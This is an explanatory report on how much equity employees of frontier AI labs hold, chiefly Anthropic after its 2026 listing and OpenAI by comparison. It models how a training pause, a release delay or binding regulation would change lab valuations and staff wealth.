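# How much AI lab employees' personal fortunes depend on racing and light regulation

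## What AI lab staff own, and what it means for their wealth to depend on speed

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Like many technology companies, they pay staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares in the employer or rights to receive them later. The equity can be worth far more than the salary. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) relayed a figure of $232 billion for the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

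Governments and lab managers are debating whether to slow AI development, and sums of that size could give lab employees a motive to oppose it. The employees who know the models best also own part of the companies that a slowdown might hurt. How much a slowdown would hurt them depends first on what they own, which is often something other than plain shares.

### Options, stock units and OpenAI's old profit units

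Dana, a hypothetical engineer, joins a private AI lab and receives stock options on 40,000 shares. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, called the exercise price. Dana's exercise price is $10. If the share price later reaches $100, she can buy each share for $90 less than it is worth, a total gain of $3.6 million. If the price falls to $8, she makes no gain, but she doesn't have to buy the shares and owes nothing.

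Dana earns the right to keep her options by staying at the lab, on a timetable called a vesting schedule. A common schedule runs for four years with a one-year "cliff," which means that the first quarter of the options vests after twelve months and an employee who leaves before then keeps none. After two years, Dana has vested 20,000 options, which account for $1.8 million of her gain at a share price of $100. Labs can drop the cliff, as OpenAI did in December 2025. In *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, Walker (2025) interpreted the change as a way to compete for scarce engineers.

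Later the lab promises Dana 4,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has worked long enough or another condition is met, and she pays no exercise price. At $100 a share, Dana's are worth $400,000. In a private company, the other condition is often a stock-market listing or a sale. Anthropic's RSUs seem to have worked this way. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), the company disclosed that it would have booked $2.9 billion of accumulated RSU expense if it had completed its listing on 30 June.

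Dana has $4 million of paper wealth, which is the value of all her vested and unvested holdings at the latest price, before any sale or tax.

When the share price falls, options lose proportionally more than RSUs. If the price drops from $100 to $75, each RSU loses 25% of its value, while the gain on each of Dana's options, which have a $10 exercise price, shrinks from $90 to $65, a loss of 28%. A colleague who joined last year with an exercise price of $80 had a gain of $20 per option and now has none, though the options keep some value for as long as the price might recover. The date of joining therefore matters a great deal, possibly more than rank. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, gives an average exercise price of 52 cents for Anthropic options granted through 2023, $1.30 for those granted in 2024 and $2.91 for all options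 outstanding in September 2026. New investors paid $83 a share at the listing. Because that gap is so wide, the typical Anthropic option moves almost exactly as a share does, and even after an 80% fall, most of the share's remaining value would be gain for the option holder.

OpenAI used to cap the returns its employees and investors could earn. It began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Any returns above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) said it negotiated the cap in advance with each partner. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times their money. A speaker in STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a talk at Stanford University, said that people who joined earlier had higher caps.

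The staff version of this was called a profit participation unit. It gave its holder a share of OpenAI's future profits but no ownership of the company. According to Raines in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, the units vested evenly over four years and cost employees nothing, but would have been worthless to anyone still holding them if OpenAI never turned a profit. In practice, they were worth what outside investors had last paid for them.

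Under OpenAI's old arrangement, every employee and investor signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even at the expense of their stake. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a competitive race, even if that meant "reduced or zero payouts to investors". A cap limited what anyone could gain from winning, but OpenAI set its terms person by person, so it may have had little effect on some employees' incentives. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all holders have owned the same ordinary stock since a restructuring in October 2025, and this stock rises in proportion to the company's value.

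### Selling, and the value of the whole company

A private lab's shares have no public market, so Dana can usually sell only when her employer organises a tender offer, in which staff may sell shares to investors or back to the company at a set price. If the lab lets her sell 5,000 shares at $100, she pays $50,000 to exercise the options and keeps $450,000 before tax. Anthropic arranged a tender offer in early 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reported that outside investors would buy the shares at a company valuation of about $350 billion, and that sellers needed at least twelve months' service. The sale closed in April at $25.91 a share, totalling about $4.66 billion, according to figures in IBTimes UK. Anyone who sold then received less than a third of the share price at the November listing.

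The company decides who may sell in a tender offer and how much, which gives it power over staff regardless of the share price. In at least two OpenAI tender offers, the limit was $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former ones, NBC Bay Area reported in June 2024. OpenAI's documents had also allowed it to buy back a holder's units for cash at "fair market value" whenever it liked. The company gave up that power and set the same limit for current and former employees after employees worried about losing access to their money.

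A listing lets staff sell their shares on a public market, but only gradually. Insiders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a fixed period after the listing so that they don't flood the market. Anthropic released its shares in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the results for 2026. The seven founders must keep most of theirs until the company reports on the third quarter of 2027 or for a year, whichever is sooner, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Outside those openings, most employees need a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The law requires at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic extends the wait to 60 days for many staff, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive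 payday* reported. An employee who learns that the lab is about to pause therefore can't make a plan and sell the next day.

People quote a company's value in two ways. Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of existing shares. Fully diluted valuation also counts the shares that options and RSUs will create. If Dana's lab has 1 billion shares in issue and has promised another 200 million, then at $100 a share its market capitalisation is $100 billion and its fully diluted valuation is $120 billion. Confusing the two can misstate what staff own, because so much of it is shares that don't exist yet. Dana's options and RSUs cover 44,000 shares, or 0.0044% of the shares in issue. Applying that percentage to the fully diluted valuation would put her shares at $5.3 million, but at $100 each they are worth $4.4 million. Mint's figure of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic at its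 listing is fully diluted.

### Racing, light regulation and the kinds of delay

A lab races when it trains and releases models at least as fast as its rivals. A lab that delays a model by a few weeks but still keeps level with its rivals is therefore racing too. This definition is based on conduct because people disagree about motive even when the conduct is clear. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence so that it can also run a "race to the top", in which it sets an example of responsible practice and market pressure pushes others to copy it.

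Regulation is light when no binding limit applies to training models, releasing them or using AI to build further AI, even if companies have made voluntary pledges. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and leading AI companies, is voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that one company backing out of such commitments could be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes binding rules instead and describes steps that Anthropic has taken by itself. Together, these proposals and steps cover most of what people mean by "slowing down", but their costs differ enough that treating them as one thing causes confusion.

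When a lab pauses training, it stops or postpones making its next model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Existing products stay on sale during a pause, so the financial cost comes later, when the next model arrives. A pause is also hard to verify. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date.

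When a lab delays a release, the model exists but customers can't use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing afterwards that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", meaning the advantage in time or quality that its best model had over its rivals' best. The lab gives up sales immediately, but its researchers may keep using the withheld model, including to build the next one. Amodei's proposed waiting period addresses that internal use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new frontier model may help develop more capable successors, and he wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days.

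A compliance duty requires the lab to do something, such as assess risks, submit models for government testing or admit outside evaluators. This takes money and staff time, but slows the lab only to the extent that it delays a launch. A cap on capability is much more restrictive. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Such a cap would be permanent if safeguards never caught up, and it might forbid the products that investors are paying for.

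The effect of a pause on a lab also depends on whether its rivals stop. In a unilateral pause, one lab stops while its rivals continue, and it loses its lead. In an industry-wide pause, all the leading labs stop or delay together, by law or by agreement, so their order need not change, though each waits longer for its future income. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

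### What "depends on" asks

To say that an employee's wealth depends on racing and light rules is to answer three questions at once. How much equity does the person hold? How far does the company's value move when it slows down or a government restrains it? And how much does that movement matter to someone who may already be rich? The first two combine in a simple identity:

change in personal wealth = holding × percentage change in share value

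Dana's holding is the full $4.4 million of shares that her options and RSUs cover. If the share price falls 25%, she loses $1.1 million and her paper wealth drops from $4 million to $2.9 million. The formula is exact as long as the share price stays above her exercise price. Below that, her options have no gain left to lose, so her loss is smaller than the formula gives.

The percentage is the hard part to estimate because it depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. If a lab pauses and its shares rise by 20% over the year, staff look unharmed. But if the shares would have risen by 50% without the pause, it cost staff a fifth of what they would have had. The identity also doesn't show whether the loss changes anyone's life. Dana may have lost the price of a house, while a founder with $400 million of shares loses $100 million in the same 25% fall, about ninety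 times as much, and still has $300 million.

One view is that staff fortunes depend on speed and weak rules, because investors have paid for rapid progress toward far more capable systems, and any slowdown lowers the value of everyone's shares. The best-known source for this view is the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, in which thirteen current and former lab employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Other people think strict rules would protect the leading labs' value, since a rich lab can afford to comply and a small challenger can't. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's plan would let incumbents shut out newcomers, in remarks relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One can also accept that the sums are enormous but doubt that they influence staff much. 24 часа's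 *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), drawing on CNN, put about 96% of Anthropic's staff above $1 million and about 600 people above $100 million, and someone with $100 million can lose a third of it and live much as before.

The 2024 letter, whose signatories included eleven people from OpenAI, is about the incentives of companies, which makes it narrower than the claim that rests on it. Equity would carry those incentives over to employees, but the letter doesn't estimate how strongly. Some lab employees clearly put other things ahead of their equity, since four of the signatories were working at OpenAI when they anonymously called for more oversight. The signatories also asked companies not to punish critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had only just backed away from making departing staff choose between their vested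 equity and the freedom to criticise the company. That kind of threat puts pressure on employees even if the share price doesn't depend on speed, because they could lose the equity itself.

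## How much equity the staff hold

Anthropic has published far more about its staff's equity than any other frontier lab. Before listing, it had to file a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives the number of options and RSUs that staff held on 30 September 2026. OpenAI is still private, so estimates of its staff's equity have to start from past share sales and a comparison with Anthropic. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI receive shares in much bigger companies, so total staff holdings there reveal little about how much the people who build AI models own.

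### Anthropic's $232 billion

On 30 September, Anthropic's staff held options on 1.77 billion shares and RSUs covering another 1.03 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026). Multiplying both by the $83 offer price produces the total that the press reported at the listing:

(1.77 billion + 1.03 billion) × $83 = $232 billion

Dividing that by about 5,300 employees gives an average of $44 million.

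The share counts are the most reliable figures available on any lab's staff, because investors can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus. The value of the shares is much less certain. On the first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The same 2.8 billion shares were worth $312 billion at the open and $272 billion at the close. Five days later the price touched a low of $80.01, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), and at that price the shares were worth $224 billion.

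Staff must also pay about $5 billion to exercise their options, at an average exercise price of $2.91. Subtracting that from the $232 billion leaves $227 billion, made up of $142 billion in option gains and $85 billion in RSUs.

Anthropic's figure for the option gains was $119 billion, but it used an earlier and lower share price. Dividing $119 billion by 1.77 billion options gives a gain of about $67 each, so the company must have valued its shares at about $70. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026) calculated nearly the same price from the shares Anthropic gave to match its employees' gifts to charity. The company gave about 28 million shares, which it valued at $2 billion, or $71.43 each.

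Employees haven't yet earned most of the $227 billion. About $73 billion of the $119 billion in option gains had vested by 30 September, and those vested gains would be worth about $87 billion at the offer price. None of the RSUs in the count had vested by the listing, because their holders hadn't worked long enough. Most of Anthropic's RSUs take four years to vest, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* (2026). Roughly $140 billion, a little over 60% of the total, therefore depends on people staying at the company.

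Staff are earning their options quickly. At the end of June, total option gains were $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion had vested, IBTimes UK reported. Over the next three months, the total grew by 21%, roughly in line with the share price, while the vested part grew by 46%. Vesting alone seems to have added about $12 billion to the vested gains that quarter.

Anthropic's accounts give much smaller figures for the same awards. At the end of June, the company had yet to record $23.7 billion of RSU costs as an expense. Accounting rules fix the cost of an RSU at the share's value on the day of the grant, so these figures leave out any later rise in the price and are a poor measure of what employees could lose.

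### What the total leaves out

The $232 billion may omit two kinds of holding. One is RSUs whose holders had already worked long enough to earn them by the time of the listing. These probably add little. According to Protos, the board granted about 91 million RSUs after June. Subtracting those from the September count leaves about 940 million in June, with a combined accounting cost of about $26.6 billion, or $28 each. A June listing would have triggered $2.9 billion of expense, which at that cost represents about 100 million RSUs, worth some $9 billion at the offer price. The true number may be lower, because companies often book more of an award's cost in its early years.

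The other omission is shares that employees already own, mostly from exercising options before September, which could add a lot more. Financial Express reported that non-founder insiders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day, or up to 316 million shares, so their full holdings would be up to about 3.16 billion shares.

How much this adds to the total depends on whether the 10% applied to unvested awards. If it did, 2.8 billion of the 3.16 billion shares are the options and RSUs already counted, and the remaining 360 million add about $30 billion, bringing the total to $262 billion. If the 10% applied only to vested holdings, staff would own about 2 billion shares on top of their options and RSUs, and the total would be around $400 billion. Both totals are somewhat too high for staff alone, since the group included consultants and some other shareholders.

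A separate problem with the average of $44 million per head is that it divides everything among current employees, although some of the options belong to people who have left. The error may be modest. Andrew Benson, chief executive of Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for private-company shares, said Anthropic had lost very few employees, in remarks relayed by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*.

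A reasonable low estimate of the equity held by current and former staff is $227 billion at the offer price. Their options and RSUs cover about 15% of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion fully diluted shares.

### The founders

These figures exclude the seven founders. According to Mint (2026), each founder holds 230 million to 240 million shares. At the offer price, each stake is worth $19 billion to $20 billion, and the seven stakes total about $137 billion, or 9% of the company. Including the staff awards, insiders hold about a quarter of the company.

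Including the founders would raise the staff average by about $26 million per person, to a figure that isn't typical of anyone. The founders also have far more say over whether Anthropic slows down. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that they jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that any four of them can decide an ordinary issue. An engineer with $50 million of options has a strong financial interest in the company's decisions but no comparable vote.

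The founders were also the only insiders who sold in the offering. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at $83. The seven founders' sales would total 23.65 million shares, the number Mint reported existing shareholders were selling. Each founder's sale was less than 1.5% of their holding, so nearly all of their fortune still moves with the share price.

### Two estimates of who has how much

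The prospectus gives individual holdings only for directors, top executives and the largest shareholders. Hill and the research firm Sacra, which covers private companies, each modeled how the remaining equity is spread, and their results look hard to reconcile. Hill estimated that 96% of staff, or about 5,100 people, hold more than $1 million. Sacra put the number at about 2,800.

The gap exists mainly because Sacra counted only vested equity. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than 80% of its current staff have joined since then. Someone who received $3 million of RSUs early in 2026 might have less than $1 million vested by the listing. Hill would count that person as a millionaire, but Sacra would not.

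Sacra's model also differs in two smaller ways. It assumed a company valuation of $1.35 trillion, about a tenth below the valuation at the offer price, which lowers its count a little. It also included former employees, which raises the count. Reuters warned in The Business Times that it couldn't verify either model. Both models depend on guesses about when people received awards, how many they exercised and how many they sold.

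Hill's results also use 2,800 in a different sense, for the number of employees with more than $10 million. IBTimes Australia reported it as the total above that level, while IBTimes UK reported it as excluding the roughly 600 people who have more than $100 million. Either way, over half of the staff have more than $10 million, so the median employee does too. The median is probably still well below the $44 million average, because a few hundred very large holdings pull the average up.

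Hill's spread fits easily within the $232 billion. On the lower reading, if everyone held only the minimum for their band, their holdings would total about $84 billion. The remaining $148 billion is what people hold above those minimums, and much of it must belong to the top 600. If the other 4,700 employees averaged $20 million each, the top 600 would average about $230 million.

Mint reported that investors who spoke to CNBC gave a lower figure for the top group, at least 400 early employees with $100 million or more. Nearly everyone in that group probably joined before 2025. If so, Hill's 598 would be equal to about 64% of the workforce at the end of 2024, and the investors' 400 to about 43%. Either figure could be right, given how much the early awards have gained.

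Hill's measure is more useful than Sacra's for estimating how much staff could lose from a slowdown, because it includes unvested awards. These awards also lose value when the share price falls, and an employee who plans to stay will see them as part of their fortune. Sacra's count is better for working out who could quit tomorrow and still be rich.

### Why the hiring date matters so much

Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an employee who received options on $1 million of Anthropic stock in 2024 now has, on average, about $66 million of stock once it vests. The same award made a year or two later would have gained far less. In the calculation below, the first two rows use the average exercise prices that Anthropic disclosed and subtract the cost of exercising. The other rows treat the award as whole shares and use the price investors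 paid at the time or, in the last row, the value Anthropic assigned to its new RSUs.

| Time of the award | Price per share | Value at $83 of an award first worth $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | $0.52 | $159 million |
| 2024 | $1.30 | $63 million |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $15 million |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $5.9 million |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $3.2 million |
| May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.4 million |
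| After June 2026 | about $64 | $1.3 million |

The middle rows may understate the gains because Protos took those prices from funding rounds, and private companies usually value their staff's ordinary shares below what investors pay for shares with extra rights. Earlier awards have still clearly gained more. An award from 2023 has grown more than a hundredfold, while one from the summer of 2026 has grown by about a third.

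The gains reached well beyond researchers. In May 2024, Anthropic advertised for an administrative business partner, who would manage calendars and process expense claims, at a salary of $140,000 to $190,000. The advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Anthropic didn't publish the size of the award. If it was options on $100,000 of stock at that year's average exercise price, the gain at the offer price would be about $6.3 million, or more than 30 years' pay at the top advertised salary.

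Krishna Rao, who became chief financial officer in April 2024, is one of the few employees whose award is public. He received 14 million options with an exercise price of $1.30, which have gained about $1.14 billion at a share price of $83. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that the ownership table in the prospectus credits him with only 9.5 million shares. Nearly all of these are options he could exercise within 60 days, and such tables leave out options that vest later. Some of the other 4.5 million are presumably options that haven't vested, and he sold some shares in April. Relying on the table alone would put his holding at about $780 million and leave out much of what he stands to gain or lose.

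Options and RSUs also belong largely to different groups of staff. The options' average exercise price of $2.91 is about half what investors paid for a share in March 2025, so most of the options must date from around then or earlier. RSUs are more common among later hires. As a crude illustration, suppose all the options belonged to the 940 people who worked at Anthropic at the end of 2024 and all the RSUs to the roughly 4,360 added since. The first group would average about $151 million each and the second about $20 million.

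The real division is less clear-cut, because some early employees have left, some later hires have options, and long-serving staff have surely received RSUs too. Still, the calculation shows that the $44 million average combines two groups in very different positions. Most of Anthropic's staff are in the later group, whose awards are smaller and largely unvested, while the earlier group holds most of the money.

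### What staff have already sold

Once employees sell shares in a lab, the proceeds no longer depend on its share price. Before Anthropic's listing, each of the main tender offers at OpenAI and Anthropic involved the sale of only a small part of the company.

| Tender offer | Buyer | Amount sold | Company valuation | Part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | outside investors | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | 1.0% |
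| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic | several hundred million dollars | $61.5 billion | roughly 0.5–1.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | outside investors | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | 1.3% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | outside investors | $4.66 billion | $380 billion | 1.2% |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | $7 billion | $852 billion | 0.8% |

The $380 billion valuation for Anthropic's April sale includes the money from the February funding round. Early reports of the sale gave a figure of about $350 billion, which excludes that money. Both figures reflect the same share price.

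Anthropic's 2025 offer was the more restrictive of its two. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that sellers needed at least two years' service and could sell up to 20% of their shares, up to a maximum of $2 million each. The 2026 offer required one year's service. An employee who sold the full $2 million in 2025 gave up about 356,000 shares, adjusted for the later share split, which were worth nearly $30 million at the listing.

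In the April 2026 sale, holders sold 179.9 million shares, which used only about 78% of the $6 billion that investors had ready to spend. Rank-and-file employees sold only some of those shares, because the sellers also included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and Rao. The total sold equaled about 6% of the shares covered by staff options and RSUs in September.

Staff evidently preferred to keep many shares that they could have sold. The most natural explanation is that they expected the price to rise, as it did. They may also have wanted to avoid the tax that a sale triggers, or to give shares to charity, since Anthropic matches gifts of shares but not gifts of cash from a sale. Some may have sold enough in 2025 to buy a house and had no pressing need for more. The $6 billion was the most the buyers would spend, and may not have been a forecast of what staff would sell.

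The shortfall is therefore evidence of staff's financial exposure, but very weak evidence of their motives. By keeping their shares, staff left more of their wealth dependent on Anthropic's future, including on any pause, but they don't necessarily oppose one. According to Weinberg, some early employees, who have the most to lose, signed a petition in July 2026 that urged the US government to lead an effort to "pace" AI development.

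OpenAI's three share sales brought its current and former staff about $15 billion. The dollar amounts grew almost fivefold between 2024 and August 2026, but the last sale covered a smaller part of the company than either of the others. OpenAI bought the shares itself in the last sale. No outside investor had to accept the price, so it is weaker evidence of the company's value.

Limits on how much each person can sell, such as the $10 million that OpenAI set for current employees in earlier offers, can hold down these totals. An employee with $200 million of equity who sells the maximum may want to sell much more. A small sale under a tight limit therefore doesn't show that staff are confident, and the amounts sold can't be scaled up to estimate staff's holdings.

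### OpenAI: an estimate by comparison

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave its nonprofit foundation 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees shared the remaining 47% with all the other investors. At the $852 billion valuation, 47% of the company is worth about $400 billion. The staff's stake must be worth well below that, because outside investors own much of the 47% and OpenAI has since issued new shares to others.

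Anthropic's ownership is a rough guide to the share that OpenAI's staff hold. Anthropic's staff awards cover about 15% of the company, or about 25% with the founders included. The higher figure is a sensible upper end for OpenAI, since some of its founders still work there and count as staff. The lower end should probably be below 15%, because the foundation and Microsoft together took more than half of OpenAI, leaving less for everyone else. At the August valuation, a 10% to 25% stake is worth $85 billion to $213 billion.

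This estimate is much weaker than the one for Anthropic. It is based on another company's ownership pattern, and each percentage point of error changes the answer by about $8.5 billion. It also depends on a private valuation, which can stay the same for months while the company's prospects change. Still, the range suggests that OpenAI's staff very probably hold tens of billions of dollars in equity and may well hold more than $100 billion.

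### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its researchers receive Alphabet shares, and Meta pays its AI staff in Meta shares. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so a delayed model wouldn't make much difference to an employee's wealth unless it hurt the whole company.

Suppose a DeepMind researcher holds $4.4 million of Alphabet shares, the same gross amount as Dana, the engineer at the hypothetical private lab. If AI makes up a fifth of Alphabet's value and a delay cuts the value of each employer's AI business by 25%, Alphabet's shares fall by 5%. The researcher loses $220,000, while Dana loses $1.1 million. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the researcher's loss would be larger if investors thought AI threatened Google's search business. DeepMind and Meta staff can also sell vested shares on the stock market without waiting for a tender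 offer, and put the money elsewhere.

Alphabet's staff have some exposure to other labs. NDTV Profit reported that Alphabet was set to become Anthropic's largest shareholder at the listing, so if DeepMind lost ground to Anthropic, Alphabet would recover part of the loss through its stake. In an industry-wide pause, the stake would no longer offset Alphabet's losses. Alphabet also sells computing power to Anthropic, which has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases with Alphabet and other suppliers, according to Mint. A long halt in training could therefore hurt Alphabet as a lab owner, a shareholder and a supplier.

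xAI's staff now receive shares in SpaceX, which also runs a rocket business and a satellite internet service. SpaceX listed in June 2026, and its listing reportedly created about 4,400 paper millionaires among 22,000 employees, or 20% of the workforce, compared with Hill's 96% at Anthropic. Those 4,400 people come from the whole company, so the figure doesn't reveal how many of them work on AI. Many had been at SpaceX for more than a decade, The Business Times reported, and built up much of their equity long before it owned an AI lab. SpaceX is also one of Anthropic's computing suppliers, which gives xAI's staff a small financial interest in a rival's growth.

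## How a delay, a rule or a lost lead changes what a lab is worth

Anthropic's staff hold at least $227 billion of equity, and how much they would lose in a slowdown depends on how far the share price falls. A share's value comes from the profits investors expect the company to make, and investors value distant profits less than near ones. A slowdown that only delays those profits lowers the share price far less than one that lets a rival take them or prevents them altogether.

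### A model with two parts

Split the value of a lab, V, into S, the value of profits from models already on sale, and G, the value of profits that need models the lab hasn't built yet:

V = S + G

If every leading lab stops for t years, each keeps S and receives G later. Investors mark down later money at a yearly discount rate, r, which is roughly the return they could earn elsewhere for similar risk. The lab's new value, V′, is:

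V′ = S + G × exp(−rt)

The factor exp(−rt) is the fraction of G that survives the wait. When r is 12%, a one-year wait leaves 88.7% of it.

A lab that stops alone also loses customers to the rivals that carried on. If l is the share of its future business that goes to them for good, then:

V′ = S + G × exp(−rt) × (1 − l)

Suppose a lab is worth $1,500 billion, about the same as Anthropic at its listing, and that S is $300 billion, G is $1,200 billion and r is 12%. These are round, illustrative numbers.

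| Event | Value lost | Share of V |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks' delay, no business lost to rivals | $17 billion | 1% |
| One year's delay for everyone | $136 billion | 9% |
| One year's delay for this lab alone, l = 40% | $561 billion | 37% |
| Permanent cap that removes half of G | $600 billion | 40% |

Stopping alone for a year costs about four times as much as stopping together, and the difference comes entirely from l. The six-week delay costs a lot in dollars, but for comparison, Anthropic's shares fell 13% between the open and close on their first day.

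Published figures from Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, follow almost the same arithmetic. He calculated that Anthropic would need about $1.2 trillion of yearly revenue in ten years to justify a $2 trillion value today, according to Asianet Newsable's *‘Dean Of Valuation’ Aswath Damodaran Says AI Has Reached Its ‘Bar Mitzvah Moment’*. If the company takes fifteen years to mature, it would need nearly $2 trillion a year. The longer wait explains nearly all of the difference, because $1.2 trillion growing for five years at his 10% discount rate becomes $1.93 trillion.

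Nobody outside Anthropic knows how large S is. Sacra puts the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion in October 2026. If sales stayed at that level forever and 32.5% of them were profit, S would be about $217 billion before tax. That may be too high, because a model that never improves would soon lose customers, or too low, because new customers are still signing up for the existing models.

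Malik Ahmed Khan's valuation for Morningstar, an investment research firm, offers a rough check. In *Inside Morningstar's Investment Analysis*, he values Anthropic at $92 a share, but at only $25, or about $500 billion for the whole company, if businesses adopt AI slowly, computing capacity arrives late and models stop improving as labs add computing power. This bad case combines three setbacks and still assumes revenue grows by 22% a year, so it doesn't measure S, but it makes $500 billion a sensible high value to try for S.

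### Which assumption matters most

Each row below changes one number in the example and leaves V at $1,500 billion.

| Assumption | One year, everyone | One year, alone | Cap on half of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9% | 37% | 40% |
| S = $100 billion | 11% | 44% | 47% |
| S = $500 billion | 8% | 31% | 33% |
| r = 9.74% | 7% | 36% | 40% |
| r = 15% | 11% | 39% | 40% |
| l = 10% | 9% | 16% | 40% |
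| l = 70% | 9% | 59% | 40% |

Damodaran used an r of 9.74% to value Anthropic, and NDTV Profit's *'You Are Not Entitled To...'* reported that this was the biggest point of disagreement among his readers, several of whom thought it too low. He replied that the expected return on US shares was about 9%, and that a 15% rate for the average American company would imply share prices of about 7.5 times earnings, when they were close to 20 times. He also thought r mattered much less than his revenue forecast. He seems to be right that r matters less for a lone pause, since moving it from 9.74% to 15% changes the loss by about two percentage points, while moving l from 10% to 70% changes it by more than forty.

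The 40% in the example is a guess, and l must also depend on how long the pause lasts. Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reported, and the American labs are usually much closer to one another. A leader that paused alone for a year would therefore fall behind its American rivals and perhaps some Chinese ones, but after a six-week pause it might still be ahead. The loss of business probably stays small until a rival's model becomes clearly better, then rises quickly. If pausing alone for six weeks cost a lab just 10% of its future business, it would lose as much as it would from a year's delay that applied to every lab.

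Holding S fixed also understates what a lab would lose by pausing alone. Rivals' new models would compete with the products the lab already sells, and if the lab lost 40% of S as well as 40% of G, its total loss would be 45% of V. In an industry-wide pause, S might rise, because no new model would make the current ones obsolete. A 20% rise in S would be worth $60 billion and would offset nearly half the cost of a year's delay.

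### Why a lead may be worth a lot or very little

AI that helps to build AI is the main reason to expect a high l. Khan counts Anthropic's growing ability to improve new models with existing ones among its chief advantages. If a follower stays exactly three months behind the leader while progress doubles in speed, the gap in quality widens because three months now contain twice as much progress. If the leader's better model also speeds up the leader's research more than the follower's model speeds up the follower's, the gap in time widens too, and a lab that pauses may never catch up.

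Customers may also stay with a lab long after its technical lead has faded. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a data company that Morningstar owns, estimated in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, shrinks by half every six to twelve months. But he argued that switching costs don't fade in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had 54% of the corporate coding market in June 2026, and customers had built it into the systems they use to test and release software. Khan is more cautious and doesn't yet treat switching costs as a fully formed advantage for Anthropic.

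The AI market could end up with one or two winners. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* describes a loop in which use of a lab's products generates data that improves them, and better products attract more use. Large labs also get discounts on computing power, and rising training costs make it harder for others to catch up.

The same analysts also set out the opposite case. Different labs' models are becoming similar in ability, the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply since 2023, and customers can switch models with almost no effort on platforms that sell several companies' models. Some of Anthropic's customers have already begun to move. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on its technology and then pushed their staff towards their own tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. Daily use of Codex,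 OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, rose tenfold in the months after early August.

Khan doubts that cheap models will take most of the corporate market. He argues in Morningstar's *What the Anthropic IPO Means for Client Portfolios* that businesses care about the cost of a completed task, and that a cheap model often needs more attempts to complete one. That helps whichever lab has the best model, so customers of a lab that paused would have a reason to buy from a rival that hadn't.

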